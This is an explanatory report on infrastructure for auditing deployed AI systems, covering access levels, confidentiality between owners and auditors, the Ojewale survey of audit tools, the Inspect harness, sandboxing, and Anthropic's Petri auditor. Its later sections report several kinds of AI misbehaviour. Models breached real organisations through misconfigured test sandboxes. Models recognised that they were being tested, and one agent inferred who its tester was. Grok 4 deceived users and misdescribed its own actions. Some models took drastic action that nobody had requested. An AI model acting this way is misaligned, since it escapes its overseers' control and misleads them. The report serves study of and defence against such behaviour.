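# Tools and infrastructure for auditing deployed AI models

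## What an AI audit is and why access is the difficulty

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system against stated claims or standards, meant to hold someone accountable for the result. The system may be a face-recognition product, a program that ranks job applicants, or a chatbot built on a large language model. The auditor may work for the company that built the system, for a firm that company hired, or for a newspaper investigating without asking permission. The model nearly always has an owner, the company that holds it and decides who may use or inspect it, and the owner withholds much of what an auditor would like to see.

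An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures what a model does or can do, for example by putting a thousand medical questions to a chatbot and counting the correct answers. An audit needs such measurements to check a claim. If the owner has advertised safe medical advice, the auditor asks whether the count supports the advertisement and reports to people who can act on the answer. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 35 audit practitioners and a survey of audit tools, treats evaluation as one phase of a longer process that also includes deciding which harms to test for and pressing for a remedy afterwards.

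*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more narrowly. Under its definition, an audit of a leading AI company combines evaluation with verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. The audit must also rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". A journalist who tests a chatbot through a paid account has carried out an audit by Ojewale and colleagues' definition but not by this one. The strict definition is a useful target, but it covers very little of the work that people have called auditing, since outsiders with no special access did most of it.

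### From housing tests to language models

The term "audit" came to computing from social science, not from accountancy. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later variant, researchers write two equally good résumés, randomly assign a name such as Emily to one and a name such as Lakisha to the other, and send them to real employers. Because the names are assigned at random, a consistent gap in replies suggests that the name is the cause. The employers must not know they are being tested, or they would behave differently.

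In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. They opened with SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which travel agents across the United States used. Staff at the airline had noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the airline adjusted the ranking to favour its own flights. Its president told Congress that the airline had built the system for this preferential display. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board responded by requiring every reservation system to disclose its ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues wanted a way to investigate platforms without such a rule or a subpoena. They also noted that housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an audit of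 an algorithm would usually target one named platform.

Course slides from Penn HCI list a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney among the early audits. She found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the user searched for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. Later audits covered face recognition and the risk scores that US courts use in criminal cases. Journalists, academics and campaigners did most of this work, and Ojewale and colleagues recount that the findings supported public campaigns and sometimes led to changes in the systems.

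Language models are the latest systems to be audited, and governments now audit them too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, assessed 30 of them between 2023 and 2025. The older audit method only partly applies to language models. In a résumé study, the researcher changes the name on a résumé and counts the replies, but a chatbot accepts any text, so the auditor first has to decide what to ask.

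### Who does the auditing

Auditors differ in how closely they are tied to the owner. An internal auditor works for the owner, though ideally not in the team that built the product. The AI ethics groups inside large technology companies have often filled this role. Internal auditors have the most access but the least freedom to publish what they find. For example, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) says that Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to the company's plans.

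A contracted third party is an outside organisation that works by agreement with the model's owner. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI models, did this kind of review of a report in which the AI company Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits to meet even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The contract gives the auditor access, but owners can influence when such a review takes place, what it covers and how much of it is published. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as a case where the audited company controlled public access to the auditor's findings. They add that a consultant whom the company pays may pass for a "third party" without providing real external oversight.

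Uninvited outside auditors need no agreement with the company whose system they audit. The best-known example is Gender Shades, the Algorithmic Justice League's audit of commercial face-analysis software. Until then, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had regularly tested face-recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups. For years it therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues observe that such work by academics and journalists is not conventionally classed as auditing. This seems odd, given that the official tester had missed the problem.

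So auditors with more access tend to have less independence. An employee can examine nearly everything but may have to keep the findings private, while an outsider who can publish anything has only a customer's view of the system. Ojewale and colleagues warn that internal audits can produce false assurance, or "audit washing", and that external auditors often lack the information for a sound judgement. Much of the infrastructure for auditing is meant to give independent auditors more access.

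### What users meet is a system

A model is a neural network together with its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Users of a commercial service reach the model through a deployed system, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions the owner places before the user's text), filters that block certain requests or replies, routing software that chooses which model handles a request, and tools such as web search. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make the same distinction in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. They point out that one model can underlie many systems with different risks.

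When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have learned in training to refuse, or a filter may have caught the request before it reached the model. The user cannot tell which happened, but the difference matters because a filter protects only the product that contains it. Another company's product built on the same model might answer. An audit of the model alone can also mislead, by reporting dangers that a filter in the finished product would stop.

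The system also changes, often without any announcement. The owner can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, retune a filter or send half the traffic to a newer model under the same product name. Researchers of online platforms already knew this problem. *Auditing Algorithms*, a survey of the field by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), lists constant change in what algorithms show people as one of the main obstacles to studying it. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to test them again. An audit's findings therefore apply to a deployed system on the dates it was tested, and checking whether users still get what the auditor tested is a separate problem.

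### Kinds of access

The usual terms for describing access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest set of them.

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. In practice this mostly means an ordinary account or an API (application programming interface), the channel through which software sends a model text and receives its replies.
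- **White-box access** lets the auditor inspect or compute on the model's interior: its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it calculates on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which indicate how small changes would alter the output. It also allows the auditor to train the model further and observe what resurfaces.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results, and the chance to question the staff who built it.

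Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access. For example, an owner might disclose the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word but nothing about the model's internal workings. Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat them separately, so an owner who promises "white-box access" has not made clear whether that includes documents.

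Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system in use. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access falls well short of what a rigorous audit requires. These positions are largely compatible, since the minimum may not be enough, and the harder question is what each further level of access reveals. At the end of 2025, most evaluators were still near the minimum, with the same public access as any other user, according to Brundage and colleagues.

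### The two-sided confidentiality problem

Owners have serious reasons for refusing auditors more access. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for its development, and can remove its safeguards by further training. Training data and usage logs may contain personal information that privacy law forbids the owner to share. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them. Casper and colleagues explain that even an auditor who was never given the weights might be able to reconstruct them from certain combinations of the model's internal values. Hurel and colleagues warn that an intruder could use an auditor's credentials to steal a model or tamper with it.

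Some motives for secrecy deserve less sympathy than others. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists defence against copyright claims over training data among a model owner's incentives for opacity. An auditor might well be looking for evidence of copyright infringement in that data.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, most importantly their test questions, though these secrets have received less attention. If the questions enter a model's training data, the model may reproduce remembered answers, and its score is no longer a good measure of how it handles unfamiliar problems. This can happen by accident if the model's owner stores incoming prompts and later trains on them. An owner could also cheat by adjusting the model's answers to the known questions without fixing the underlying fault. Bucknall and colleagues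 mention that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, because testing it on the fully held-out part would have sent those puzzles to servers that OpenAI controlled. In fields such as cybersecurity, the questions themselves may be dangerous, so a government tester would have to be careful about releasing them to a company.

Bucknall and colleagues state the conflict in set notation. Let $I_M$ be everything the model's owner knows and $I_E$ everything the evaluator knows. The owner has a private set $P_M \subset I_M$, and the evaluator needs some set $R_E \subset I_M$ for the evaluation. The evaluator also has a private set $P_E \subset I_E$, and the owner needs some set $R_M \subset I_E$. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something the owner keeps private ($P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$) or the owner needs something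 the evaluator keeps private ($P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$). If both are true, the privacy problem is mutual. "Information" here includes access to the model itself and assurances, such as a guarantee that the version under test is the one on sale.

Each of the two ordinary ways of running a test removes one of these overlaps but leaves the other. When the auditor works through an API, the weights never leave the owner's servers, so the owner's main secret is safe, but every test prompt must pass through machines the owner controls. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, describes the customary protection as contracts and "zero-logging" protocols, under which the owner promises not to keep the prompts. An outside auditor has little means of checking that the owner has kept this promise. In the original audit study,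 by contrast, a landlord in the 1970s did not know that the test was happening and had no copy of the script.

In the reverse arrangement, the owner gives the weights to the auditor, who runs the tests in private. This keeps the auditor's questions secret, but the owner must trust the auditor's security, staff and good faith indefinitely, since nobody can recall a copied file. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, notes in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* that a confidentiality agreement is almost impossible to enforce once the information has been shared. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) claims that every earlier AI evaluation had left one side with this kind of risk. OpenMined has an interest in the claim, since its software ran the 2026 pilot that tried to protect both parties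 at once. The claim is also too broad, because when a company publishes its weights, an auditor can download them and test in private without risking anyone's secrets. But the auditor then has only the bare model, without the prompt, filters and tools of any particular product.

Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors do white-box work on the owner's premises, citing the inspection of nuclear sites as a precedent. The auditor can then examine the weights without taking away a copy. However, the tests still run on the owner's machines, so the auditor's questions are no better protected from the owner than they were over the API.

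## The functions an audit tool must perform

An audit has to protect each side's secrets, but the auditor also has to learn that a system may be doing harm, decide what would count as acceptable behaviour, collect evidence, measure it, publish the result and persuade somebody to act. Ojewale and colleagues call any resource that helps with this work an audit tool, so the term covers checklists and public databases as well as software. They sorted the tools they found into seven stages of an audit.

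The survey is part of a wider effort to equip outside auditors. By early 2022, the Mozilla Foundation had set up an Open Source Audit Tooling project under Deborah Raji, one of the survey's co-authors, to work out which tools auditors need and how to get people to build them. The plan was to survey and classify existing tools, then move on to audit challenges or new products. The survey by Ojewale and colleagues corresponds to the first step.

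### How the survey counted tools

Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and charities. They began with auditors they already knew and then followed up referrals, so the sample leans towards their professional circle.

Their catalogue started in August 2022 with 148 tools from academic papers, news articles, government reports and existing lists. Searches on Google and GitHub added 181 by October, and the catalogue gained another 61 by September 2023, for a total of 390 in the February 2024 version. The total is 435 in the abstract of the version published in 2025. The stage counts below come from the 2024 version.

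| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Complaints, incident reports, lists of systems in use | A system to audit and a suspected harm | 45 | AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm |
| Standards identification and management | Laws, principles, the owner's promises | Criteria for the audit | 194 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
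| Transparency infrastructure | A model or data that the owner controls | Controlled access for the auditor | 13 | The US government's Face Recognition Vendor Test |
| Data collection | The live system and its users | A record of how the system behaves | 43 | Selenium, which operates a web browser automatically |
| Performance analysis | The record and the criteria | Measurements and explanations | 126 | Fairlearn, which compares results between groups |
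| Audit communication | Measurements | Findings that outsiders can understand | 2 | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets |
| Advocacy | Published findings | Pressure for a remedy | 14 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, where campaigners share resources |

The counts total 437, which implies that some tools appear under more than one stage. The body text of the same version gives slightly lower counts for most stages, such as 116 for performance analysis, but the ranking is the same.

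Standards and performance analysis account for 73% of the entries. Ojewale and colleagues group harms discovery, communication and advocacy as the stages that serve accountability, and count six times as many tools in the other four stages. One of those four, transparency infrastructure, also has a gap, with only 13 tools. Standards, the largest stage, contains little software. It includes 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists and similar self-assessments, and only 8% of its tools come with any code or data.

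The imbalance predates the survey. *Putting AI ethics to work* (Dotan, 2021) summarises a catalogue by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman that listed 39 concrete AI ethics tools by the end of 2020. Nearly all of them were for organisations assessing themselves.

### From a complaint to a standard

Suppose a county welfare office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefit claims, using a model it rents from a technology company. A legal-aid charity suspects that the chatbot misinforms people and decides to audit it.

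The charity first needs to know which errors to look for. Harms-discovery tools collect reports from users, list the systems that governments have deployed, or help affected people describe what went wrong. Twitter, for example, used HackerOne, a platform for rewarding outsiders who find faults, to let the public examine its image-cropping algorithm. Without these tools, the charity hears only from clients who come to its office. If the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she is ineligible, she will probably not apply and may never discover the mistake. The charity could spend its whole budget testing for offensive language when the damage comes from the chatbot giving the wrong deadline for appeals.

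Incident databases would only partly help. Ojewale and colleagues observe that these databases mostly record harm after it has happened, often from second-hand reports. The auditors they interviewed wanted to involve affected people from the start, but worried about exploiting them or consulting them for show. Researchers are still working out how to involve them well. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (2026) reports on design workshops, built around two health applications, on how to support auditors who have no AI expertise.

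The charity then has to define a bad answer. A usable standard might require the correct deadline in at least 99 of 100 answers and a mention of the right to appeal in all of them. A statement that AI "should be fair" is too vague to determine whether an answer fails if it gives the correct deadline but omits the right to appeal. Unless the charity and the welfare office agree on a standard, the office can accept every measurement and still deny that the chatbot failed.

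Although this stage has the most tools, the practitioners were unhappy with it. Some found the frameworks too vague to apply, and others found them too narrowly focused on fairness. One civil-society auditor worried that policies were adopting the language of audits without naming metrics, and asked, "What are we auditing for?" An interviewee at a large technology company wanted regulators to set a legal minimum in plain language, describe technically precise ways to meet it, and list best practices separately.

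### Collecting evidence

The welfare office has a log of claimants' typed questions, and the technology company has the model. Transparency infrastructure would let the charity study both while the owners keep control of them. PySyft would suit this because it runs an outsider's approved code on data the outsider cannot see. Without such access, the charity has to guess what claimants ask, and its guesses may be tidier than the real questions. For example, a volunteer might write "What is the deadline for an appeal?" where a real claimant would write three sentences about a letter she has lost.

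Practitioners distrusted the official channels that exist. Ojewale and colleagues found that for-profit companies had built 75% of the tools in this stage. Companies often require auditors to explain their purpose before granting API access, which gives the companies a chance to prepare. Interviewees also reported that companies left out details such as how they had sampled the data or which model version it came from. One said that companies mostly grant access to people who will praise the technology. Access can also disappear. Interviewees cited Reddit and Twitter, which had begun charging heavily for their APIs.

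The charity could gather its own evidence instead. It could use Selenium to write a script that opens the welfare office's page, poses as claimants of different ages and family circumstances, submits 2,000 questions and saves the replies. Auditors call this a sock-puppet audit. Volunteers copying the replies by hand might manage 40, and a fault that affected one answer in 50 would then have about a 45% chance of appearing in none of them.

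Collecting data independently takes a lot of work. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that scrapers, the programs that copy data from websites, nearly always have to be custom-built and "break all the time". A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was understanding what a dataset's tables and columns meant and finding useful measures in them. The survey found no tools designed to manage or process audit data. The journalist still preferred to work from outside, because a system's outputs are what affect people and auditors invited inside may see very little.

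Outsiders also face retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let users donate data. Facebook at first suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, had required this, but backtracked after the regulator called the statement inaccurate. Auditors also feared that breaking a website's terms of service might expose them to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law with no clear exemption for public-interest research. One interviewee reported that the target of an audit had blocked publication, and another that the target had unduly restricted the audit's scope.

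### Measuring the answers

Performance analysis turns the 2,000 saved replies into measurements. Without it, the welfare office can dismiss each bad answer the charity found as an exception. Some tools for this stage send questions to a model and score the replies. Fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 instead take a table of a system's decisions, along with each person's group and often the correct decision, and calculate how results differ between groups. In an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, 62% used existing tools of this sort, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

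A common fairness measure, the demographic parity difference, compares the share of each group that receives a favourable decision:

$$\Delta = \max_g P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=g) - \min_g P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=g)$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the chatbot tells someone they qualify for a benefit, and $A$ is the person's group. If it says this to 60% of the men and 45% of the women who ask, the difference is 15 percentage points, but a larger share of the men in the test may have qualified. The charity would do better to look only at people who qualify ($Y=1$) and compare how often the chatbot wrongly turns them away, $P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A=g)$. Toolkits can calculate both figures, but the auditor has to know which one is relevant to the suspected harm. The chatbot replies in sentences, so before using a toolkit, somebody has to read each reply and record whether it told the person they qualified.

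Several practitioners doubted the methods inside popular tools. SHAP, which had the most popular GitHub repository in this stage, uses a method from game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Ojewale and colleagues cite researchers who argue that such estimates are prone to misuse, and note that official guidance often suggests SHAP anyway. Interviewees also questioned tests on simulated people, who might have combinations of characteristics that no real claimant has. There were few tools for checking whether a product works at all, which is the charity's main concern. About 30% of performance-analysis tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools, and proprietary methods are harder for other people to check.

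### Getting the fault corrected

Suppose the charity finds that the chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadline in 12% of its replies. It has to explain this to claimants, reporters and county officials, few of whom will read a statistical appendix. The catalogue's two communication tools only visualise datasets, and Ojewale and colleagues found no registry where auditors could deposit their reports. A neighbouring county about to rent the same chatbot would have no obvious place to look for the finding.

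Publishing results can be simple. *AI Audit Challenge Finalists*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists a bot by Neal Lathia of the British bank Monzo. Once a week, the bot tests Google's sentiment-detection API against an open dataset and adds the scores to a public timeline. The charity could publish a weekly count of wrong deadlines in the same way.

If nobody presses for a remedy, the welfare office can hear the charity's findings and leave the chatbot unchanged. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub is a suitable tool for this audit because it supports people who fight algorithm-based cuts to public benefits. The charity might find lawyers there, or campaigners who have faced a similar system. Ojewale and colleagues advise auditors to publish concrete demands, such as a product update or a recall, because earlier research found that these strongly influence how the audited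 company responds. In the survey of 152 practitioners, over 65% said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

In Ojewale and colleagues' scheme, judgement and consequences follow advocacy, and the process then returns to harms discovery. For example, the welfare office might correct the deadline by giving the chatbot new instructions, which might introduce a different error.

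### Scattered tools and audit-washing

Auditors had trouble finding and choosing tools, even where suitable ones existed. The tools are spread across hundreds of organisations, and few resources explain how to combine them into a complete audit. Many interviewees built their own. A government auditor thought existing tools would only complicate the work, and an internal auditor said that controlling the testing infrastructure gave the team power within the company. But home-made tools need upkeep, which funders seldom cover for long. One interviewee suggested giving tools expiry dates so that nobody relies on an outdated one. Nearly all the interviewees wanted shared infrastructure, such as a central repository of tools and guidance.

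Having many measurement tools but little else to support an audit makes it easier to give false assurance, which is known as audit-washing. Suppose the welfare office runs a fairness toolkit on its chatbot and finds that it gives the wrong deadline to 12% of men and 12% of women. The office could truthfully announce that the chatbot had passed a test for gender bias, even though it gives many people the wrong deadline. Ojewale and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an auditor measures the accuracy of software marketed as predicting "criminality" without asking whether anyone should sell it.

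The AI Now Institute, a US research institute critical of the technology industry, objects to making audits central to accountability. It argues that industry has led the development of this approach, and that audits put the main burden on those with the fewest resources. The charity's audit illustrates the second complaint, since a small organisation has to find faults in a large company's product. Without the audit, though, people outside the welfare office and its supplier might never learn about the wrong deadlines. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* proposes a standing body to keep audits rigorous and up to date, modelled on arrangements in aviation, nuclear energy and financial accounting. Such a board could help with the weak standards that practitioners complained about, but the charity would still need access and money.

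The tools themselves receive little scrutiny. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) examined 37 publications that evaluate such tools and found that most tested whether the tools were easy to use, while few examined whether they changed how people develop AI. World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis* warns that governance tools can create false confidence unless someone measures how well they work.

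### Limits of the survey and later catalogues

The survey covers mostly English-language tools from Western organisations. Ojewale and colleagues tried translated queries on foreign search engines such as Baidu, found nothing new, and concluded that their method had probably missed some tools. They also relied on public listings, so the survey largely omits companies' internal software. They stopped collecting tools in September 2023, before most of the current software for testing language models appeared.

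The number of tools is only a rough guide to what auditors lack, because it gives one statement of principles the same weight as Selenium, which thousands of programmers use for purposes unrelated to auditing. Having only two communication tools doesn't prove that auditors struggle to publish, since a word processor and a website may be enough. The interviews are better evidence of need, although the researchers asked about obstacles in general and sorted the replies into the seven stages afterwards.

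Later catalogues are more current but less selective about purpose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was still adding entries to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in August 2026. One addition that month, GovAI, gives Australian public servants access to AI models and training and is not really an audit tool. According to the OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, its automated search takes in only code repositories that are already popular with programmers. ChatGPT assigns labels such as purpose and target users, and a review follows. The popularity filter probably works against new tools for small campaigning groups. However, the catalogue covers some of the audit stages that have fewer tools. The OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* entry, for instance, describes an open collection of AI failures that could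 help an auditor decide what to test.

A tool's inclusion in the catalogue is not evidence of its quality. The OECD's *Mozilla Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) Project* entry includes a disclaimer that the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists. Holistic AI, a company that sells auditing services, nevertheless presented the listing of its own tools as the OECD's "acceptance" of them. A welfare office looking for an audit could easily mistake this for certification.

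Many evaluation tools exist, but Ojewale's 2025 follow-up, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, argues that they often work in a single language and ignore the setting in which people use a model. Ojewale and collaborators built benchmarks in six languages and found that the performance of language models varied considerably between them. If its 2,000 questions were all in English, the charity would therefore learn little about the chatbot's answers to claimants who write in another language.

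## Software that questions a model and scores its answers

An evaluation harness is software that gives a model test questions, scores its answers and saves a record of the run. These steps follow a standard form so that another auditor can repeat the test or run it on a different model.

The UK AI Security Institute released *Inspect*, a widely used open-source harness, in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation tools. Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own harness after trying Inspect for three months, according to the institute.

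### One question through the harness

An early guide to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* includes a small test of whether a model can work out what other people believe. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model must say where Hannah will look for the sweater.

The question and its correct answer, "pantry", form one row of the dataset, which can be as simple as a spreadsheet with a column of inputs and a column of targets. The harness then runs a procedure, which Inspect calls a solver, on each row. In this test, the solver asks the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and asks the model to criticise and improve it. An adapter translates each request into the format the model's API accepts. The auditor can put the same question to another company's model by changing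 only the model's name in the command.

Suppose the model replies that Hannah took the sweater out of the bucket, so she will look in the pantry. A scorer that searched for the word "pantry" would accept this answer, but it would also accept "in the bucket, not the pantry". The guide therefore uses a language model to grade the reply against the target. By default, Inspect uses the model under test as its own grader. An auditor should normally choose a different one, because a model that misinterprets the question may also mark its own wrong answer as correct. Some tests, such as multiple-choice ones, don't need a grading model because the scorer only has to compare letters.

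Finally, the harness logs the model's name, the solver's steps and settings, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed, and each question with its reply, target and score. A second auditor can use the log to dispute a grade without querying the model again. But the log covers only what passed through the API, so it would not show whether the owner had added a hidden system prompt or sent the question to a cheaper model.

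A harness also cannot check whether a question tests the right thing. Hannah moved the sweater herself, so the model can correctly say where she would look without understanding that people sometimes hold false beliefs. It is harder to say where Noah would look, since he left before the move. The question about Hannah is a useful control, but a high score on questions like it would show only that the model can follow a story.

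### Tests in which the model acts

Many current evaluations test agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. In a "capture the flag" test, for instance, the agent gets a command line on a practice computer and has to find a hidden string of text. Scoring is easy because the agent's answer either contains the string or doesn't. But the harness has to run whatever commands the model produces, and some may be destructive.

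Inspect runs these commands in an isolated environment called a sandbox, usually a container (a sealed-off space within an operating system). The model runs outside the sandbox. When the model outputs a command to list the files in a folder, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the result to the model. Each test item gets a new sandbox, so files left over from one item can't affect the next.

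In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tool isolation limits what the model can request, host isolation protects the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls which other machines the model can reach. The institute offers ordinary containers for getting started and, for high-risk tests, full virtual machines, which are harder to break out of.

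A sandbox may allow internet access that its user doesn't expect. The container settings that Inspect generates block all network access, but a custom configuration replaces them completely. Unless the custom configuration also blocks the network, the container software's default applies and allows internet connections. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide adds that the block covers only processes inside the container. A web-search tool, or a scorer that the auditor wrote, runs outside the container and may still have internet access.

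In 2026, misconfigured test environments let models reach the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during such tests. Auditors who set hacking tasks should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run, to confirm that it is closed. If a task needs a network, the environment should allow only a short list of connections. It should also contain no passwords or keys that work elsewhere.

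A transcript shows which commands the model issued, but investigators also need to know which machines those commands reached. A separate log of every attempted connection, stored where the model cannot alter it, would show this. Any connection outside the list should also trigger an alarm that stops the run, because a log read a week later only helps to establish the damage.

Blocking the network doesn't hide everything from the model. In one experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent whose only outside connection was to language models still worked out which organisation was running it. This could distort the results, because a model may behave differently when it can identify its tester.

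### How settings change the score

Two auditors can run the same test on the same model and report different scores because they chose different settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how government testers from nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, tried to measure this effect. It was their third joint exercise, and they were more interested in the testing method than in how well the models did.

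One institute tested two open models, called E and F in its write-up, on hacking tasks. It started with common settings of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied them. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered model F's accuracy but hardly affected model E. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, because model F tended to stop early and model E continued without making much progress. The institute warns that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens, so a low limit could hide some of its ability.

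The number of attempts allowed can greatly change an agent's score. An agent that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has a $1-(1-0.2)^{10} \approx 89\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A company could accurately report the 20% figure to play down its model's hacking skill, or the 89% figure to advertise it.

Faults in the test environment also affected the results. The two models ran into bugs in the practice computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks and meets a bug in 24 of those failures. Its score is 40%, or 53% if the auditor discards those 24 tasks. The higher figure isn't necessarily fairer, because the tasks in the exercise could still be solved by other routes, and discarding only failures can never lower a score. An auditor who excludes a faulty task should do so whether or not the agent solved it.

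A second group tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and people who spoke each language checked the judgements. The two judges disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Auditors can partly correct for these errors if people grade a sample of the same transcripts.

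The exercise covered few models and had limited statistical power, so its figures are weak evidence about other models. The exercise does show why auditors should publish their settings. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the institutes have since agreed that evaluators should describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them and should check transcripts for faults. The institutes had not settled how to test whole systems rather than models.

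Auditors who tune the settings to get the best performance from a model should do so on different tasks from those they use for testing. Using the same tasks for both can overstate what the model can do, as the institute explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

### Petri, an automated auditor

A fixed list of questions can only reveal faults that somebody thought to test for. It also suits single answers better than long conversations, in which a model may be cautious at first but give in after ten messages. Human testers can adapt to the model's answers, but they are slow. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, uses another language model as the tester.

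In Petri, an auditor model tests a target model, and a judge scores the conversation. A researcher starts by writing a seed, a short instruction describing a situation to explore. One seed supplied with Petri tests whether the target encourages the delusions of a user having a manic episode. The auditor uses the seed to invent the user, write a system prompt for the target and begin the conversation. If the target asks to use a tool, the auditor makes up the result. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach.

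The conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 traits, such as flattery or awareness of being tested, and cites the messages that support each score. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* guide, running the full set of more than 170 seeds usually takes a few hours, and a model provider may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. Such a block could stop an outside auditor before the audit is finished.

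Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each target twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored all 362 transcripts for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall and rarely helped with misuse or deceived users. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic action that nobody had requested. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would act on its own initiative and then, when questioned, misdescribe what it had done.

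Anthropic's model therefore tied for the best result on a test that Anthropic designed. The judges from two competitors give some protection against biased scoring, but Anthropic still chose the seeds and the traits. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to draw out a wider range of behaviour, so users who leave it on may see different results.

The scores depend on the choice of seeds, so they do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If half the seeds give the target a reason to lie, it will probably lie more often than if one seed in 20 does. Anthropic therefore advises readers to compare models with each other and not to attach much meaning to the absolute values.

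Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. To make this less likely, Anthropic rewrote its seeds with more realistic detail and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the two changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. The researchers could count only the suspicions that models stated, so they don't know how much the changes affected unstated ones.

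The changes also made several models less likely to take drastic action unprompted. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed this to some models never noticing the temptations, rather than to better behaviour. The rewritten seeds surrounded each temptation with routine material and introduced it later.

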